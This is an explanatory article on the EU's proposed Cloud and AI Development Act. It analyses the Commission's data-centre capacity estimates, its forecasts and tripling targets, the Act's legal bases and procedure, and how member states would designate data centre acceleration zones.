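# How the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would expand computing and data-centre capacity

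## What the Cloud and AI Development Act is and where it stands

The Cloud and AI Development Act is a draft EU regulation on computing infrastructure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 3 June 2026 as COM(2026) 502. Before it becomes law, the European Parliament has to agree on a text with the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states sit. In the memorandum that opens the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Commission says it is legislating because the EU has too little computing capacity, in too few places, and depends heavily on cloud and AI suppliers from outside Europe. The Commission aims to triple the capacity of the EU's data centres within five to seven years.

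### Data centres, cloud services and megawatts

A data centre is a building or group of buildings full of servers, which are computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. The servers rely on on-site equipment such as transformers, backup batteries, cooling systems and fibre links. Some organisations run data centres only for their own use. Others rent out the computing, and most of that business is now called cloud.

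ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, defines cloud computing as network access to a shared pool of computing resources that customers can draw on by themselves and on demand. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, sets out ENISA's classification of cloud services. At the most basic level, customers rent infrastructure, such as a virtual machine on which they install their own operating system. At the next level, they rent a platform with tools for building and running their own applications. They can also use a finished application, such as office software or videoconferencing. All these services run on physical machines in data centres, so a law about the cloud has to deal with land, permits and electricity.

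AI adds to the demand through both training and running models. To train a model, a developer runs a very large body of examples through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. Running the finished model, also called inference, means giving it a new input and computing a response. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, need high-performance computing for training. Running a model takes fewer resources, it adds, though a large one still needs powerful servers, while a small one fits on an ordinary computer. That comparison holds for a single use. A popular chatbot answers requests day and night, so running it can easily take more computing over its lifetime than training it did.

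Training an AI model and running it also differ in where they can happen. Training does not have to respond quickly to users, so a developer can do it wherever power is cheap. When a model serves a person waiting for a reply or a machine on a factory floor, it may need to run on a nearby server, because distance adds latency, the delay between a request and its answer. The Commission specifically warns that Europe's shortage of data centres puts low-latency computing at risk, and it wants new capacity spread across the member states.

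The industry usually measures a data centre by electrical power. IT load is the power, in megawatts (MW), that the computing equipment can draw. The building as a whole needs more than that. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy the whole data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the electricity reached the computers.

A hypothetical data centre with 100 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.3 would draw 100 × 1.3 = 130 MW from the grid. The extra 30 MW would go mostly to cooling and to losses in power conversion and distribution. If the site ran at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year, it would use 130 × 8,760 = 1,138,800 megawatt-hours, or about 1.14 terawatt-hours. Real data centres seldom run at full load, so this figure is an upper limit for the given PUE.

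The conversion is easy to misuse. Operators normally report PUE as an average over a year, but on a hot afternoon the cooling works harder and the site may draw more than 130 MW. The network operator has to plan for that peak. Announcements of "a 100 MW data centre" also often leave open whether the number refers to the IT load or the grid connection. If it refers to the connection, a PUE of 1.3 leaves only about 77 MW for computing. Megawatts also measure electrical power rather than computing capacity, so a hall of new chips can do far more work than a hall of old ones with the same IT load.

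### From the Draghi report to the June 2026 package

The idea of an EU law on cloud and AI capacity comes from Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. His report *The future of European competitiveness* appeared on 9 September 2024, and the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan followed on 9 April 2025 (European Parliament, 2026). Draghi argued that the EU's long-term growth depends on its digital transformation, which requires computing and AI. He urged the Commission to expand computing capacity in the EU and regain control over data and cloud services, and recommended an act to do both.

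Henna Virkkunen, now the Commission vice-president in charge of technology policy, received a mandate in 2024 to develop the act, according to Marcelin's *Cloud and AI development act* (2025). The action plan then presented the future law alongside AI factories and AI gigafactories, which are publicly backed computing centres. The Commission opened a consultation on the same day as the plan and was processing the responses by 3 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. The proposal appeared eleven months later.

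The Cloud and AI Development Act was published as one of four documents in the European Technological Sovereignty Package. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, lists the others as the Chips Act 2.0, an EU Open Source Strategy and a Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in Energy. Only the two acts are legislative proposals. The Commission wants lawmakers to read them together because the Chips Act 2.0 concerns the semiconductors that go into computing hardware.

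"Sovereignty" in the package's name refers mainly to the second of the two problems the Commission identifies. By the Commission's count, three non-EU hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres worldwide) control over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share of the EU market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission argues that because the EU has too few data centres, European companies have to send critical workloads through foreign hyperscalers' infrastructure.

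More data centres could solve the EU's capacity problem but still leave cloud providers' market shares roughly where they are. A shortage of computing capacity does constrain cloud services, which the European Parliamentary Research Service describes as the next stage of the same value chain. Yet if an American hyperscaler builds a large site in Germany, EU capacity rises while dependence on American providers stays the same or grows.

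### What the proposal contains

The proposal's main provisions are in three titles, which Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) summarises. Title II covers research, development and deployment. It would set up a Cloud Leadership Initiative and an AI Leadership Initiative to support projects, and create centres that help organisations test and adopt AI. It would also require each member state to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy, and support frontier AI priority projects, which are multi-country projects to build advanced AI. Title III covers data-centre capacity. Member states would designate acceleration zones, where permits should come faster, and the Commission would select data centre strategic projects for extra support. Both would monitor how much computing the EU has and how much it is likely to need. Title IV covers sovereignty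 and public purchasing. It would grade cloud services on four levels according to their independence from non-EU control, require governments to assess which level each public service needs, and add matching purchasing rules. It would also create the EuroCloud Federation, a voluntary scheme through which public bodies could share data-centre and cloud capacity.

The act is proposed as a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state, without the national implementing laws that an EU directive requires. National governments would still have to pick the zones, and their planning and environmental offices would have to process the applications.

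Title III also depends on laws outside the proposal. The Commission would use the rating scheme under the Energy Efficiency Directive to decide which data centres count as sustainable. For electricity, Title III builds on the European Grids Package, a separate set of measures on how member states can speed up grid connections, for example by considering how ready a project is instead of serving applicants strictly in order of arrival. If the grid measures stall, Title III would be much less effective even if Parliament and the Council adopted every article unchanged. Monitoring would be added to the yearly exercise under the Digital Decade Policy Programme, the EU's existing set of digital targets, which tracks edge nodes (small computing sites close to users) but has no target for data-centre capacity.

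### Why the proposal needs two treaty articles

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and every proposal has to name the treaty article it is based on. This proposal is based on Articles 114 and 173(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

Article 114 concerns the internal market, the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. It lets Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws, replacing differing rules with common ones, where this serves the establishment or functioning of that market. Article 173 concerns the competitiveness of industry. Its third paragraph allows the EU to adopt specific measures to support member states' own action, "excluding any harmonisation of the laws and regulations of the Member States". The two articles differ because the treaty gives the EU and its members shared power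 over the internal market, so EU rules can displace national ones there. In industrial policy, the EU may only support, coordinate or supplement national action.

Article 173(3) is a sufficient legal basis for a research initiative or a network of AI centres, because neither changes any member state's planning rules. Requiring every member state to designate zones and handle permits there in a particular way needs a different basis, so the binding parts of Title III depend almost entirely on Article 114.

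Article 114 has limits too. In a judgment of 2000 that struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising, the Court of Justice held that the internal-market power does not give the EU a general power to regulate, and that a measure must genuinely improve the conditions for the market's functioning. Faster permits for data centres arguably meet that test, because developers compare countries before they invest, cloud providers sell across borders, and a shortage in one country raises costs for customers in others. A sceptic could object that a slow building permit in Portugal does not hinder anyone's trade with Finland. The European Parliament's official summary of the file, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, lists improving the single market through a uniform legal framework among the general objectives, which is the kind of purpose Article 114 requires. The Court has read the article fairly generously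 since 2000, so the internal-market argument would probably succeed, though it is easier to make for common rules on cloud services than for rules on local construction.

### The procedure up to December 2026

Both articles require the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council decide as equals. In Parliament, a member of the lead committee, the rapporteur, drafts a report with amendments, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate for them. In the Council, national officials work through the text before ministers adopt a position, which needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Negotiators from the two institutions then usually meet with the Commission to agree on a common version.

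The Council's secretariat circulated the proposal to national delegations on 4 June 2026, filing it under telecommunications, cybersecurity, the internal market and competitiveness. Parliament debated the whole package in Strasbourg on 16 June. In July the Socialists and Democrats, one of Parliament's larger groups, chose the Italian member Nicola Zingaretti as their shadow rapporteur (Magenta, 2026, *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing*). The public could send the Commission feedback until 30 August, according to *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*, a digest from eco, the German internet industry association.

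On 11 November Parliament presented a report on the act, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Members of Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European technology companies grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). On 18 November the European Parliamentary Research Service still classed the act as legislation in progress.

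Both treaty articles also require lawmakers to consult the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups. In its non-binding opinion, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the committee welcomes the objective but wants the financing "secured rather than assumed" and social and environmental conditions attached to the acceleration zones. It also doubts that faster grid connections will help much without enough power generation.

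Support for the proposal comes mostly from within the EU. The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) supports it, as does Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, which also asks for changes in *Cloud AI Development Act*. Opposition comes mostly from non-EU interests. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) gives the view of CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies. The opponents' main worry is access to the European cloud market, so the dispute is mainly over Title IV. The capacity measures in Title III have drawn different criticism, closer to the EESC's questions about money and electricity.

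The treaty sets no deadline for a first reading, so earlier laws are the best guide to when the act might take effect. The first Chips Act took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force, and the AI Act took a little over three years. At those speeds, the Cloud and AI Development Act would enter into force around the start of 2028 or in the second half of 2029, respectively. The Commission's five-to-seven-year period, counted from June 2026, ends between mid-2031 and mid-2033. Even on the faster schedule, the new rules would be in force for only three and a half to five and a half years of that period, and member states would have to spend some of that time designating zones before any developer could apply to build in one.

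## How much computing capacity the EU has and how much it aims for

The EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity but has no complete official count of its data centres to use as a starting point. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of larger data centres to report on their sites. Only about 770 sites, roughly 36% of those eligible, reported data for a Commission technical report of June 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*.

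For the proposal, the Commission relied instead on a study it had requested in 2024 from a group of consultancies led by Technopolis. It published the main figures in June in its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies the proposal. The full report, *Study on Cloud and AI Development in the EU* (2026), followed on 11 August. That left outsiders less than three weeks to examine the study's methods before the public feedback period closed.

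### Capacity in 2025

The Commission puts the EU's installed capacity in 2025 at 12.4 gigawatts (GW) of IT load. The consultants started from Data Center Map, an online directory of commercial sites, and added sites from their own survey and hyperscaler sites known from public sources. They left out data centres that companies run for their own use, which include most dedicated supercomputing. Including public-sector capacity, the total is 13.9 GW.

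Other counts are higher, mainly because they cover more. The industry association EUDCA counted 14,784 MW across Europe in 2025, up from 10,539 MW in 2023, according to Enlit World's *Europe's data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. Analysts at 451 Research put capacity at 18.7 GW at the end of 2024 and expected 21.3 GW a year later (Naschert and Dlin, 2025). The 451 Research count includes companies' own data centres, cryptocurrency mines and several countries outside the EU. It also measures the power supplied to the sites, which may include power for cooling.

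These figures don't contradict each other, but the proposal doesn't specify which one is the baseline for tripling capacity. Tripling 12.4 GW (12,440 MW before rounding) would bring capacity to about 37.3 GW, while tripling the 13.9 GW that includes the public sector would bring it to almost 42 GW.

### The capacity gap and how the consultants estimated it

The consultants estimated demand in 2025 at 15.3 GW, almost 3 GW more than supply. They projected supply and demand to 2036 using quite different methods, which are described in the second part of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

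To forecast supply, the consultants assumed that every site listed as under construction would be running by 2026, and they spread the capacity of planned sites evenly over 2026 to 2030. From 2027 the forecast splits into low, central and high scenarios, informed by a telephone survey of 100 companies with 280 data centres. The consultants also capped how large data centres could become relative to each region's power generation, at 20% in the central scenario and 10% in the low one. The high scenario had no cap.

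For demand, they started from corporate budgets. In the central scenario, companies' IT spending rises to 3.7% of turnover by 2032, and their spending on data centres grows by 14% a year until 2030. The central scenario gives these results:

| GW of IT load | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 15.3 | 37 | about 56.5 | 61.5 |
| Capacity without the Act | 12.4 | 28.1 | 40.5 | 42.5 |
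| Capacity gap | 2.9 | 9 | about 16 | 19 |

The Commission wants capacity to meet the EU's needs by 2035 but gives no demand figure for that year. The 56.5 GW in the table is calculated from the 2030 and 2036 figures, assuming steady growth between them.

Across three scenarios, the European Commission projects that demand will exceed data-centre capacity by 7 to 13 GW in 2030 and by 12 to 23 GW in 2036. The 2030 figures for the high scenario are inconsistent. Demand is nearly 40 GW and capacity is 33 GW, a difference of about 7 GW, but the stated gap is over 13 GW.

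Any figure for the capacity gap is an estimate, because it depends on how much more capacity customers would buy if it were available at an acceptable price. The market shows signs of scarcity. The European Commission cites a record-low vacancy rate of 7.4% in Europe's leading markets and a 51% rise since 2022 in asking prices for leases of 100 kilowatts. It also expected customers to take up more new space in 2025 than operators added, for the third year running. These figures are decent evidence of a shortage, but they are little help in determining whether it is 1 GW or 3 GW.

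### Compared with the United States and China

The EU has about 20% of the world's installed data-centre capacity and the United States has 42%, although their economies are similar in size. Going by those shares, the United States has roughly 26 GW, or between 7 and 8 MW per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 2.75 MW in the EU.

The Commission also cites a wider gap for 2022, with 1 MW per 100,000 people in Europe and 12 MW in the United States. These figures must come from a different counting method, because they would give the United States about 40 GW in 2022, far more than its share of the world total implies for 2025. The more recent ratio, a little under three to one per person, is safer to use.

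China and every other country share the remaining 38%. Electricity use gives a rough idea of how large China's data-centre sector is. According to International Energy Agency figures cited by the European Commission, data centres used about 180 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024 and 100 in China. The Commission itself estimates 105 terawatt-hours for the EU. Because the methods differ, one can conclude only that the EU and China are probably in the same range, well behind the United States.

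It is less clear than the Commission suggests that the EU is falling further behind. The Commission writes that North America and Asia-Pacific will expand faster and increase their share of the world's computing. But it also compares its central forecast with a Goldman Sachs projection of 122 GW worldwide in 2030, and in that comparison the EU's share rises from 20% to 23% even without the Act. If those figures are right, the EU would gain ground on the rest of the world as a whole, though it could still lose some to the United States.

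### Concentration in a few hubs

Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland hold 65% of EU capacity, with their main hubs in Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam and Dublin. Ireland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Denmark, Sweden and Finland have high capacity relative to their populations.

The hubs grew for commercial reasons. Frankfurt, Paris and Amsterdam had good network connections and many business customers nearby. Ireland had undersea cables to North America, low corporate tax and a welcoming government. Later operators built where networks and customers already were. Some hubs have now reached the limits of their electricity grids, and Dublin and Amsterdam have restricted new sites.

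One disadvantage for countries far from the hubs is higher latency. Using Microsoft's network as an example, the European Commission puts the round trip for data between Poland and Frankfurt at 10 to 15 milliseconds, compared with less than 5 between Frankfurt and Amsterdam. A chatbot user wouldn't notice the difference, but it could matter to a financial technology company in Warsaw, which is the Commission's own example, and to machines that have to react in real time. Latency is therefore a reason to have some capacity in every region, but not necessarily a large amount.

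The Commission reports higher prices both in crowded hubs and in regions with few data centres, which makes the price evidence harder to interpret. Scarce capacity could explain the high prices in the hubs, and weak competition could explain those in the other regions. If so, building more data centres in Poland or Portugal would help local customers but do little to lower prices in Frankfurt.

Excluding hyperscalers' own sites, established markets have 57% of capacity in 2025, secondary markets 32% and developing markets 11%. The yearly figures in the European Commission's annex keep these shares fixed until 2036, so the forecast can't show whether capacity will become less concentrated on its own. But the accompanying text describes slower growth in developing markets, which would worsen the imbalance.

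### Three versions of the tripling aim

In the memorandum that opens the proposal, the European Commission aims to triple EU capacity "in the next five-to-seven years" and to reach the needed capacity by 2035. The attached financial statement, which estimates costs and staffing, has a stricter target. It says the EU should "at least triple" its capacity by 2030, as a step towards meeting its needs by 2035, although a later passage again gives five to seven years for the tripling.

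The looser deadline is also now a year later. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, the Commission first announced the goal of tripling capacity within five to seven years, which meant 2030 to 2032. It repeated "five to seven years" in June 2026, which moved the period to 2031 to 2033.

The differences between deadlines matter because growth compounds. Tripling capacity in *n* years requires a yearly growth rate of the *n*th root of 3, minus 1. The table compares the rate for each deadline with recent and forecast growth.

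| | Years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Triple between 2026 and 2030 | 4 | 32% |
| Triple in five years | 5 | 25% |
| Triple in seven years | 7 | 17% |
| EUDCA's count for Europe, 2023–2025 | 2 | 18% |
| Commission forecast without the Act, 2025–2030 | 5 | 18% |
| Commission forecast with national fast-track areas, 2025–2030 | 5 | 22% |

Tripling capacity in seven years would require growth slightly below the recent rate, while tripling it in four would require nearly twice that rate, starting immediately. Growth was similar to today's between 2018 and 2023, when capacity rose by 17% a year in the main European hubs, including London, and by 23% a year in secondary markets, which started from a smaller base.

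If growth is counted from 2025, the year of the 12.4 GW estimate, the required rate falls to 25% a year. The consultants expected capacity to reach 15.1 GW in 2026, up 22% from 2025. Capacity would then still have to grow 25% a year to reach 37.3 GW by 2030.

The EU would have to add about 22 GW in those four years. That is the equivalent of 222 data centres with 100 MW of IT load each, or slightly more than one a week. Without the Act, the EU is forecast to add the equivalent of 130.

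The Commission projects that without the Act, EU capacity would reach 36.4 GW in 2033, at the end of the seven-year period. That is within 1 GW of triple the current level, a mark the EU would pass in 2034, with 38.6 GW. Tripling capacity within five years would require more than the growth projected without the Act, and tripling it by 2030 would require more than the Commission expects from its own measures. The policy option it rates as most effective at adding capacity relies on nationally designated fast-track areas and a national facilitator for projects, much like the proposal's acceleration zones and single information points. Under that option, capacity would reach 33.2 GW in 2030, 4 GW short of tripling, and pass the mark in 2031.

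So the option would bring the tripling forward by about three years if the forecast of its effect is sound, but there is reason to doubt it. The consultants assigned each policy option a growth rate between those of the central and high scenarios, rather than calculating how many extra megawatts faster permits would produce. They gave this option the full high-scenario rate of 15% a year until 2036. The high scenario assumes major investment in electricity grids, enough for power to stop limiting data centres, which faster permits can't achieve by themselves. The forecast also starts the extra growth in 2027, when the Act is unlikely to be in force.

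The aim for 2035 is even more sensitive to assumptions. With fast-track areas, capacity is forecast to reach 56 GW that year, almost equal to the interpolated demand in the central scenario. But in the low scenario, demand is only 43 GW in 2036, and the central forecast puts capacity within 1 GW of that even without the Act. In the high scenario, demand is 83 GW, far above the 60 GW of capacity forecast with fast-track areas.

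### What the Act would require the Commission to monitor

The articles on capacity do not set a target of tripling it. Article 15 would require the Commission to identify and monitor the EU's available computing capacity, including small sites close to users, and the demand for data-centre capacity. The Commission would also have to monitor the size of the capacity gap and any underserved areas it identifies with the member states, which could then use those areas as acceleration zones.

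This is weaker than the option the Commission assessed, which included deployment targets as well as monitoring. The EU's Digital Decade programme sets a target of 10,000 small edge sites by 2030, but Article 15 would not require any member state to deliver a set quantity, and nothing would happen automatically if capacity fell behind. A binding target would also be difficult, because private companies build most data centres and governments can't order them to invest. However, a published path with yearly milestones would let outsiders see early whether the EU was falling behind its aim.

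Article 15 also doesn't specify a unit of measurement, define demand or set a deadline for the first assessment. But member states would have to designate their first acceleration zones within six months of the Act's entry into force, so some would probably choose locations before the Commission had identified any underserved areas.

More detail is in the financial statement, where the European Commission lists performance indicators. For capacity, it would track:

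- installed IT load in MW, by member state, and the EU's share of world capacity
- general-purpose and AI-optimised computing, measured also in FLOPs
- the utilisation rate of EU capacity, together with PUE, water use and emissions
- the share of new capacity outside existing hubs and in underserved regions
- yearly public and private investment
- the use of new energy-efficient technologies, clean energy and waste heat.

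A second group covers the conditions for building, including the average permitting time, the administrative burden on operators, the number of member states with simplified permitting, and the share of projects delayed or cancelled because of regulatory or infrastructure barriers. The list also includes the share of idle capacity in each member state and the share of capacity that European providers own.

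The indicators on permits and delays would be the most useful in the first years. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so installed megawatts in 2029 will mostly reflect decisions companies made before the Act applied. If the zones weren't working, permitting times would not fall and projects would keep dropping out, and this would be visible well before the capacity figures showed a problem.

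The list of indicators gives no starting values or targets for each one and does not define one of them, a "cost competitiveness index". It is also outside the articles, so it would not bind the Commission once the regulation is law. In the impact assessment, the Commission wanted energy-efficient technologies in at least 80% of new installations. The financial statement still includes this priority, but without the percentage.

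### What megawatts leave out

IT load is a sensible measure for planning buildings and grid connections. It also sets an upper limit on computing, because a site can run only as much as its power supply allows, as the glossary in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) explains. But it is misleading when policymakers treat it as a measure of computing. The European Commission uses "data centre capacity" and "computing capacity" interchangeably, although it acknowledges in a footnote that megawatts don't indicate the type, number or capacity of the chips inside.

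Newer chips can increase a site's computing capacity without increasing its power capacity. A country could also add many megawatts of ordinary servers and gain very little capacity for AI.

That second case is plausible. The consultants estimate that only 12% of EU capacity in 2025, about 1.5 GW, was ready for AI, meaning that it had the power delivery and cooling for dense racks of AI chips. Such sites need a different physical layout from the start, and older buildings are difficult to convert. By 2036 the share could be between 35% and 85%, with 64% in the central scenario. For the same total in megawatts, the capacity able to run demanding AI systems could therefore be more than twice as large at the top of that range as at the bottom.

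The FLOPs indicator is meant to cover this. FLOPs are floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI and scientific computing, and a machine's speed is usually measured by how many it can perform per second. That number depends heavily on precision, since a chip performs far more operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which suffice for much AI work, than on the 64-bit numbers common in scientific simulation. Manufacturers also quote peak speeds that real programs seldom reach. The indicator would need a fixed precision and a rule on whether to use peak or sustained speed, and the Commission has proposed neither.

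Collecting the data would also be hard, because many data-centre operators rent space to customers who install their own servers. The Commission notes that these operators wouldn't know what their customers use the server rooms for. The Commission would have to ask the customers, including hyperscalers, who may regard their chip numbers as a trade secret.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Outside forecasts are mostly lower than the Commission's. 451 Research, which covers a wider region and a wider range of sites, expects capacity to grow from 21.3 GW at the end of 2025 to 36 GW by 2030. That is about 11% a year, against 18% in the Commission's central forecast. Projections cited in Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* show EU capacity doubling by 2030. The Commission describes its projection as broadly in line with the literature, but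 the example it gives is a forecast by the property company Savills of 13.1 GW for Europe in 2027, when the Commission's central scenario has 17.9 GW. The 4.8 GW difference is larger than the whole capacity gap in 2025.

The supply forecast may be too high because companies announce more projects than they complete. The consultants included planned sites in their forecast, and the Commission expects 25 to 30% of announced projects to be significantly delayed or downsized under present conditions. Fewer completed projects would widen the gap between supply and demand if demand held up.

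Demand could be higher or lower than forecast. Only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI, according to data in the impact assessment, so the forecast depends on how quickly the rest adopt it and how heavily they use it. Implement Consulting Group's *Clearing the cloud* (2025) also projects that EU capacity will triple, but in a scenario of widespread AI adoption. More efficient chips and models could reduce the power needed for each task, but they would also make computing cheaper, and customers might then use much more of it. The forecast may also be too low because a method that starts from European companies' IT budgets can easily miss computing for consumers, or for foreign AI developers who want to run their models in Europe.

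The consultants' figure of 37 GW for EU demand in 2030 has some outside support, as they found other estimates of around 35 GW for Europe. Demand in 2036 is much less certain, and is almost twice as high in the high scenario as in the low one. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the third opinion from the Commission's internal quality-control body, was positive. Its key issues were public purchasing, open-source software and the cost of moving applications between clouds, so the positive opinion is not specific support for the capacity forecasts.

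### Getting more from existing machines

More efficient use of existing data centres could close part of the gap. The 2025 shortfall of 2.9 GW equals 23% of installed capacity, so existing sites could cover it by doing about a quarter more useful work per megawatt. By 2036, closing the gap this way would require 45% more useful work per megawatt, beyond any efficiency gains the forecast already assumes.

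How realistic this is depends on what "utilisation" means, which the financial statement doesn't define. Only 7.4% of space in the leading markets is vacant to lease, but there is more room if utilisation is measured by electricity. At the Commission's average PUE of 1.29, the EU's data centres would use 12.44 × 1.29 × 8.76 = 141 terawatt-hours in a year at full load. The Commission's estimate of 105 terawatt-hours implies that they run at about 75% of their rated power on average.

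Neither measure shows how much of the time processors are doing useful work. An idle server still draws a good deal of power, and a customer may rent machines around the clock for a task that takes an hour. Better scheduling, moving less urgent work to the night, or sharing idle machines between organisations could recover some of that time. The proposed EuroCloud Federation would let public bodies share machines in this way.

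Some of this slack is useful, because operators keep spare machines for busy periods and breakdowns. A hospital or bank may also be unable to let outsiders use its servers. Running machines harder takes more electricity, which is a problem in hubs where the grid is already full. Perhaps most importantly for AI, the idle machines may be unsuitable, since 88% of capacity is not ready for dense AI hardware. Spare time on an ordinary server is little use to a company that needs a large cluster of AI chips.

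## Designating a data centre acceleration zone

A government's choice of acceleration zones would largely determine which projects the Act speeds up. Inside a zone, a developer would be entitled to assistance from a single information point, a permit procedure of at most 12 months and the benefit of an aggregated baseline permit. Outside the zones, national procedures would mostly stay the same.

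### Who would have to designate a zone

Article 10(1), in the text that the Council of the EU circulated, would require every member state where "data centre capacity is being deployed" to designate at least one zone. The proposal sets no threshold for "being deployed", so the duty probably reaches all 27 countries. A government could try to avoid it by arguing that nobody is currently building a data centre on its territory, which would be an odd result, since such a country is likely to be short of capacity.

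The proposal sets no minimum size for a zone, so a government with little interest in data centres could technically comply with the article by designating a single plot in a business park.

When choosing a location, governments would have to consider eight aspects:

- the location and size of the area, and the smallest and largest facilities that developers could build there
- present and future grid capacity, and the scope for on-site storage and clean power generation
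- present and future network connections
- how far the zone could help to phase out old copper telephone networks
- present and future facilities that could reuse the data centres' waste heat
- the measures the government has taken to speed up permits in the zone
- a preference for brownfield sites, where someone has built before, over greenfield sites
- the area's ability to function sustainably, including its environmental impact, carbon emissions and resilience to climate change.

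The proposal requires governments only to "consider" grid capacity, so a government that found too little capacity and designated the area anyway would arguably have complied. Before drafting the law, the Commission assessed a stricter policy option, which required fast-track areas to have the characteristics a data centre needs, including guaranteed grid capacity, either existing or future. Governments would also have reserved some areas for data centres of particular value to the EU and received technical help from a coordination hub inside the Commission. The proposal's articles on zones contain none of these measures.

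The article doesn't rank the eight aspects, and they can easily conflict. A disused factory on the edge of a city is a brownfield site that may still have a strong grid connection and could send waste heat to nearby homes, but it may have no room to expand. A greenfield site beside a high-voltage line has room for a very large data centre, but there may be nobody within 20 kilometres who could use the heat.

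The first aspect gives governments more influence than it first appears to. A government could set a maximum facility size to keep one huge campus from occupying most of a zone. A high minimum would exclude small edge sites.

### Network operators and local plans

Article 10(4) would require governments to involve and coordinate all relevant national, regional and local authorities. They would also have to involve telecoms operators and the electricity companies that run the high-voltage grid (transmission system operators) and the local lines (distribution system operators). The electricity companies matter most at this stage, because they know which substations have spare capacity and who has already asked for it. Where appropriate, governments would also have to analyse each zone's energy needs.

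Article 10(4) would involve network operators, but it would not oblige them to reserve capacity for a zone or let them veto a bad location. Before designating a zone, a careful government would ask the operator to state in writing how many megawatts it could supply at the site, and by what year. If the government published a zone without these figures, developers would have good reason to doubt that power would be available.

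The other weakness is in spatial plans, which set out what may be built where. In many countries the municipality writes the most detailed one. Article 10(3) would require planning authorities to "consider including" provisions for data centres in the zones and the infrastructure they need. A municipality could decline, and the ministry would then have a zone where the local plan allowed only farming or warehouses.

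The Commission found that national and municipal planning rules often don't mention data centres, so developers in some countries need a rezoning decision first. Bulgaria's zoning rules, for example, have no adequate category for data centres. A government could avoid the problem by agreeing on the plan change with the municipality before designating the zone, or by choosing land where the plan already allows heavy industrial use.

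Article 10(3) contains two firmer duties. Governments would have to make all relevant planning data available to data-centre operators. This would help because developers now search for sites with incomplete information; for example, no public register shows which areas have spare electricity. If a plan needs both a strategic environmental assessment and an assessment of its effects on protected habitats, authorities would also have to combine the two and, where applicable, cover affected water bodies in the combined assessment.

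### One large zone or several small ones

Suppose a country wants room for five data centres, each with 100 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.3. Together they would need 5 × 100 × 1.3 = 650 MW from the grid.

If the government put all five in one zone, it would have to prepare only one energy analysis, one set of environmental assessments and one baseline permit. The data centres could share a substation, fibre routes and perhaps a cooling-water supply. Network operators could plan one big reinforcement with some confidence that customers would use it. But few sites in Europe could supply 650 MW without new high-voltage equipment. Nearly all the electricity would become heat, far more than most district heating networks could absorb in summer.

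With five zones of 130 MW each, the government could use spare capacity in different parts of the grid. More towns could use the waste heat, and more businesses would have computing nearby. The main drawback is the extra administration, which would require five sets of assessments, five local plans and five groups of officials, some of whom would never have handled a data centre.

A successful court challenge to the single zone would hold up all 500 MW of IT load, compared with 100 MW for a challenge to one of the five zones. Such delays can lead a developer to abandon a project, as Apple did with a data centre in Athenry, in the west of Ireland, after objections and appeals had held it up for years.

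One zone is probably enough for a small country. A large country with several regional grids has good reason to designate more, and the proposal would let it start with one and add others.

### An existing hub or an underserved region

A zone in a hub such as Frankfurt or Dublin would probably attract enough interest, but its data centres could face a long wait for electricity. According to the Commission, connecting a new data centre to the grid takes around 7 to 10 years in Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Paris or Dublin, and around 3 to 5 years in emerging markets such as Italy or Spain.

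At present waiting times, a zone in a congested hub would contribute almost nothing to the aim of tripling capacity unless somebody had already secured grid capacity for it. If the Act entered into force at the start of 2028 and governments designated zones six months later, a developer who then applied for a connection in Spain would get it between mid-2031 and mid-2033, the same two years in which the Commission's five-to-seven-year period ends. In Frankfurt, the connection would come between mid-2035 and mid-2038. Projects already well advanced in the queue would do better, and reforms to the queue could shorten the wait for everyone.

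A zone in an underserved region may get power sooner, but a government can't make companies build where they see few customers, even with faster permits. The best candidates are probably regions that have spare grid capacity and a large group of potential users who are served from far away, as in Warsaw. AI training could also suit a remote zone, although it would do little for local businesses that need nearby computing.

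Article 15 would not require a government to choose one of the underserved areas that the Commission identifies, so a government could put its only zone in its most crowded data-centre hub.

### A deadline that falls before the law applies

The deadline for the first zones is six months after the Act enters into force, but under Article 48 the regulation would apply only one year after entry into force.

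EU laws often enter into force before they apply, which gives people time to prepare. Between the two dates, a regulation is law, but most of its duties don't bind anyone yet. If the Act entered into force on 1 January 2028, the first zones would be due by 1 July 2028, six months before the article that requires them would start to apply on 1 January 2029.

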